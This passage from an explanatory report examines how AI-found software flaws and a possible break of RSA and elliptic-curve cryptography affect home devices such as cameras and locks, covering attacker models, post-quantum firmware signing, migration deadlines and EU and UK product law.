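The long-run case for defenders, that products could have fewer exploitable flaws each year, applies only to products that someone maintains. If a manufacturer has abandoned a camera, nobody will install the fixes that AI finds. Those fixes can even make the camera less safe. Each time the maintainers of a shared library repair a flaw, attackers learn about an error that is still present in every abandoned device that uses the library. An abandoned camera therefore accumulates publicly known flaws for as long as it stays in use.

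### Three attackers compared

How well each protection works depends on which abilities the attacker has. The table compares three cases.

The public-model attacker uses the best AI models available in December 2026, including open-weight models without safeguards. It can exploit many known flaws quickly and some new ones, but still fails against well-protected targets.

The flaw finder can, within days, find and exploit any software flaw it can reach. OpenAI's safety policy sets a similar threshold, classing a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for instance, the model can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The model failed Irregular's most difficult challenges, which suggests it hasn't quite reached it, but a model as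 capable as the flaw finder may be only one or two generations away.

The codebreaker can do all of this and also calculate RSA and elliptic-curve private keys from public keys with a practical amount of computation. The table assumes that AES and the post-quantum methods ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain secure.

| Protection | Public-model attacker | Flaw finder | Codebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES with a random key | Holds | Holds, but the attacker may take the key from a device | The same, and the attacker can also calculate keys agreed by RSA or elliptic curves alone |
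| Hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM | Holds | Holds between the two ends, but not at a hijacked end | Protects recorded traffic, but not against a server with a forged certificate |
| Codes by text message or app | Fail if the owner uses a fake site | Fail in the same way, or through a flaw in the service | The same |
| Passkey based on an elliptic curve | Holds against fake sites | Fails if the attacker takes over the phone or the service | Fails if the attacker gets the public key |
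| Firmware signed with RSA or an elliptic curve | Usually holds | Fails if the attacker can reach a flaw in the update code | Fails if the attacker can deliver an update |
| Prompt security updates | Stop most attacks on known flaws | Shorten each attack, but new flaws remain | Can't repair the old algorithms, only replace them |
| A service that is switched off | Holds | Holds | Holds |

An owner who keeps their camera up to date and uses a unique password and a passkey is reasonably safe from mass attacks by someone using publicly available AI models. A skilled person using the same models to target one household might still get in.

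Encryption and login checks remain useful against an AI that is good at finding vulnerabilities because they limit which code it can reach. A well-designed camera checks the server's certificate before accepting commands. An attacker who has taken over the home router can therefore send malformed data to the camera's Wi-Fi and TLS code, but not to the much larger body of code that handles commands from the company. A login on an online service similarly makes it harder for strangers to attack features that only logged-in users can open. Manufacturers can therefore concentrate on securing the small amount of code that handles messages before these checks are complete.

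The codebreaker removes much of that advantage. An attacker who can forge the server's certificate can pose as the company, and the camera will pass the attacker's commands to all the code behind the certificate check. The attacker can then exploit errors in that code that were previously out of reach. A break in public-key cryptography would therefore expose encrypted traffic and also make ordinary software flaws more dangerous.

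## Replacing weak encryption in devices already in use

If attackers learned to break elliptic curves and RSA, manufacturers would have to replace those algorithms in products people already own, because no patch can repair them. On a phone, one update can replace most of them. Replacing them in a door lock, an electricity meter or a car may take years, and some devices will keep their old algorithms until their owners throw them away.

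### Why a phone can switch sooner than a lock

A phone has gigabytes of memory, and one company usually controls its operating system. Many apps use the TLS code that comes with the system, so one update can give them all a hybrid key exchange. The phone offers the hybrid in each handshake, and a server that doesn't yet support it uses an elliptic curve instead, so phones and servers don't have to switch at the same time.

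A smart lock may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, and it has to work with hubs and phones from other companies. The Matter smart-home standard has no alternative to P-256, so a lock that switched to another algorithm by itself couldn't connect to them. An electricity meter may stay in place for 15 years or more and send its readings over a slow radio link, and changing its encryption means the utility has to change its own systems too. A car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and only a workshop can update some of these computers.

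Post-quantum methods also need more space. The table gives sizes in bytes. For key agreement, the last column is the size of the message the other side sends back.

| Method | Use | Public key | Private key | Signature or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Both | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-512 | Key agreement | 800 | 1,632 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 2,400 | 1,088 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,560 | 2,420 |
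| ML-DSA-65 | Signatures | 1,952 | 4,032 | 3,309 |
| LMS (hash-based) | Signatures | 48 | 44 | 1,620 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (hash-based) | Signatures | 32 | 64 | 7,856 |

Storing a few kilobytes is rarely the main difficulty, and a device can keep a short seed and regenerate the private key from it. Sending a few kilobytes can be harder, because the low-power radio in many Matter locks limits each frame to 127 bytes. A P-256 signature fits in one frame, but an ML-DSA-44 signature needs at least 20.

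Calculations also take working memory. Reddy (2026), in *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, works through the example of ML-KEM-768. Its public grid has nine polynomials, each with 256 coefficients of two bytes, and the calculation uses three further lists of three polynomials:

9 × 256 × 2 + 3 × (3 × 256 × 2) = 9,216 bytes

A device that generates the grid one piece at a time needs only about 2.5 kilobytes. Without such savings, signing with ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, takes at least 79 kilobytes. An earlier version of the guidance, Reddy's *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), reports that ML-DSA signing can fit into 8 kilobytes but becomes much slower. Checking a signature takes as little as 3 kilobytes without slowing much.

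Signing time also varies, because ML-DSA discards unsuitable attempts and tries again. ML-DSA-65 needs about five attempts on average, but a device has to allow for up to 22 attempts to finish 99% of its signatures. This matters for a battery-powered lock that signs something each time it connects, but not for a device that only checks firmware signatures.

Some keys are in hardware that supports only old algorithms. Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) are security chips that hold a computer's keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. The computer could use a stronger algorithm in ordinary software, but malicious software could then copy the key. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key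 in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on the disk, but the cost of breaking P-256 is not public.

### How a firmware update reaches a camera

A signed update typically passes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer hashes the new firmware and signs the hash with its private key.
2. The camera downloads the firmware and signature from the manufacturer's server over TLS.
3. The camera's current software checks the signature with a public key it already has. It also checks that the version number is higher than its own, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old version with known flaws.
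4. The camera saves the new firmware beside the old one and restarts.
5. Code in the chip's read-only memory (ROM) checks the signature on the bootloader, a small program that in turn checks and starts the main firmware.

An update can change the algorithm in step 3, but not the ROM code in step 5. Bootlin's *The NIST's new plan for digital signatures* explains that manufacturers make this code unchangeable because an attacker who could replace it could disable every check that follows.

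Suppose attackers can forge P-256 signatures. The manufacturer prepares an update that makes its cameras require ML-DSA signatures instead. The cameras can check only P-256 signatures, so the manufacturer has to sign this update with P-256. An attacker can forge a P-256 signature on a malicious update, and the cameras would accept either update.

The camera's update software will reject the forgery if the genuine update arrives first. Otherwise, the attacker's software can block the manufacturer's update from then on. TLS helps only if the attacker can't also impersonate the update server.

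The manufacturer therefore has to finish the change before forgery becomes practical. If half of the remaining cameras install the update every 30 days, as in the earlier example, a manufacturer that starts 30 days before that point leaves half of its cameras exposed.

In some devices, the manufacturer sets the trusted keys at the factory and nobody can change them later. In a mailing-list discussion, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) proposed calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later". *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes new protection for firmware as urgent because firmware stays in use for a long time and is difficult to update.

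### Adding a stronger signature in advance

If the ROM can check only old signatures, the manufacturer can still use the old algorithm, while its signatures are trustworthy, to sign one last bootloader that requires a stronger signature on everything it starts. Bootlin suggests this for chips limited to 2048-bit RSA, which a 2024 NIST draft would no longer allow for new signatures after 2030.

This solves a compliance problem but only partly stops a forger. The ROM would still start a malicious bootloader with a forged signature, but the attacker would first have to write that bootloader into the device's storage, which usually takes physical access or another software flaw.

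Hash-based signatures suit firmware well. Their security depends on how hard it is to reverse a hash, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than lattices. To sign one bit, a manufacturer picks two random secrets, x₀ and x₁, and stores their hashes, H(x₀) and H(x₁), in the device. The manufacturer later reveals x₀ to sign a 0 or x₁ to sign a 1. The device hashes the revealed secret and checks that the result matches the stored hash for that bit.

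Signing the 256-bit hash of a firmware file takes 256 of these pairs. To sign a different file, an attacker would need at least one secret that the manufacturer hasn't revealed. Each set of pairs is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secrets.

The LMS signature standard combines many one-time keys into a tree of hashes, so the device stores only the value at the top. The version in the table above can sign 32,768 updates, enough for one a week for 630 years. But the manufacturer must never use a one-time key twice, even after restoring a backup. SLH-DSA has no such restriction, but its signatures are nearly five times as large.

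OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, built SLH-DSA signature checking into its ROM. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, a 2024 article by the company zeroRISC, explains that a chip designed today may still be in use in 20 years. The team preferred SLH-DSA to ML-DSA partly because ML-DSA relies on lattice methods, which are newer. SIKE, another post-quantum method, had survived years of analysis before researchers broke it. Anthropic's lattice papers add to the case for this caution. A drawback of OpenTitan's early start is that the ROM in the first chips follows the version of SLH-DSA from NIST's competition, while later chips follow the final standard.

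During the transition, a manufacturer can sign each update with both the old algorithm and a post-quantum one. The device must require both signatures, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one.

A manufacturer can also install a second public key at the factory and keep the matching private key offline until it is needed. If both keys use P-256, the spare helps when the first private key is stolen, but not when an attacker breaks P-256 itself. A spare that uses hash-based signatures helps in both cases, provided the device can permanently disable the first key.

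Most of these remedies require a manufacturer that still exists and has its private key. If a company closes and nobody keeps that key, cameras that accept only signed firmware will reject a repair from anyone else.

### How far the migration has gone

Post-quantum key agreement has spread fastest where a few companies control the software at both ends. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare. The messaging app Signal added post-quantum key agreement in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024. In 2025, iOS 26 added hybrid post-quantum key agreement to iPhone apps that use Apple's standard networking code.

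We can't infer much about cameras from the browser figure. The TLS hybrids work only with TLS 1.3, and many consumer devices still use TLS 1.2, so manufacturers have to move those devices to TLS 1.3 first. Matter, low-energy Bluetooth pairing and WPA3 still depend on elliptic curves. Manufacturers can't replace those curves until the standards bodies specify alternatives and other companies adopt them.

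Signatures are further behind. Valsorda wrote on 2 December that ML-DSA certificates were nowhere near as widely available as hybrid key exchange. Size is one reason. A TLS server commonly sends two certificates, each with a public key and a signature, and also signs the handshake. With P-256, these keys and signatures take

2 × (64 + 64) + 64 = 320 bytes

and with ML-DSA-44 they take

2 × (1,312 + 2,420) + 2,420 = 9,884 bytes

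Browser makers plan to avoid most of this increase with Merkle tree certificates. A certificate authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. A browser that already has the signed top needs only the hashes along one path, which is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million certificates. Google expects certificate authorities to offer these certificates very early in 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). A camera that rarely contacts an update service may not have a recent tree top, and would then need a full-size signature.

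Until then, Chrome is moving websites to stronger versions of the old algorithms by rejecting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key. Google's own certificate authority accounts for about two-thirds of those certificates. Chrome will still accept websites' own P-256 keys, although Google urges site owners to replace them.

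Chrome's rule does not make cameras safer, because a camera uses its own list of trusted authorities. The rule could even cut some cameras off, because if a company moves its server to a new authority, a camera whose list includes only the old one will not connect. The company can keep a certificate from the old authority for those cameras, but they then remain exposed to forgery.

Passkeys will also take time to replace. The phone or hardware key, the browser and the service all have to support a new signature algorithm. The owner then has to create a new passkey for each account, and the service has to delete the old one so that an attacker can't use it. Some hardware keys, such as YubiKeys, don't accept firmware updates, so their owners would have to buy new ones.

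| Deadline | Who it applies to | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Suppliers of US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 15 March 2027 | Certificate authorities and websites | Chrome stops trusting authorities' P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both finish moving their own systems |
| 2029 | Google | Google finishes moving its own systems |
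| 2030 | US federal agencies | Agencies complete the transition |
| 1 January 2031 | UK organisations with high-value data or critical systems | They finish their most important changes |

The Chrome date and the AI companies' date were set after the December warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their critical systems sooner. The US and UK government deadlines predate the warning. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the federal deadline forward from 2035.

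NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), supports that order. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report gives federal milestones of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, and NIST's standards will disallow the old methods altogether after 2035. These dates do not require a company to update a camera it has already sold to a household.

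### What EU and UK product laws require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network, though cars and medical devices have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also inform affected users.

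The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. If people can expect to use a lock for longer than five years, the manufacturer has to take that into account. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release. The Act calls for state-of-the-art protection of data but does not name any post-quantum algorithm.

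The reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027, but the duty to provide updates generally applies to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. If attackers exploit a flaw in a camera from 2022, the Act requires its manufacturer to report the flaw but not to fix it. Manufacturers would not have to report a theoretical weakness in P-256 until there was reliable evidence that attackers had used it.

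The UK has banned universal default passwords in new consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. The manufacturer must also say how to report a security problem and how long it will provide updates, but the law sets no minimum period. The rules don't apply to devices bought before that date, so a camera bought in 2020 can keep its factory password. The rules also don't require manufacturers to replace P-256.

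### Whether to hurry

Replacing these algorithms takes years, and a later update can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. A manufacturer that waits for proof of a practical forgery may update its cameras too late to protect them. Valsorda would put the transition ahead of all other work in cryptography, though he accepts that flaws letting strangers run code on a device may matter more.

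Purchases made now can also create problems for decades. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Hurst suggests that buyers ask how a device can change the algorithm that checks its firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

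The UK's NCSC wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up the change. Otto reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommends better general security and "a measured approach" to the change for most other users. That is sensible advice for households, because they can't change the algorithms in a camera themselves and the attacks they face now mostly exploit weak passwords and old software flaws.

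Hurried changes can also create new flaws, like the skipped check in wolfSSL's ML-KEM code. The Chrome deadline, for example, leaves little time for testing. A 90-day certificate issued after mid-December will still be valid on 15 March, so authorities have about two weeks from the announcement to stop issuing such certificates from P-256 keys. Hurst notes that most operations teams avoid changes at this time of year. If an authority makes a mistake, visitors to some websites will see a warning, whereas a mistake in a lock's bootloader could leave thousands of locks unable to start.

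How quickly to replace encryption therefore depends on which part is changing. A hybrid key exchange is fairly safe to add now because it keeps the elliptic curve's existing protection. Manufacturers should start work on a new firmware check early but release it gradually, beginning with a small group of devices. If a chip is still being designed, they should add a hash-based check before production, because they can't add one to the ROM afterwards.
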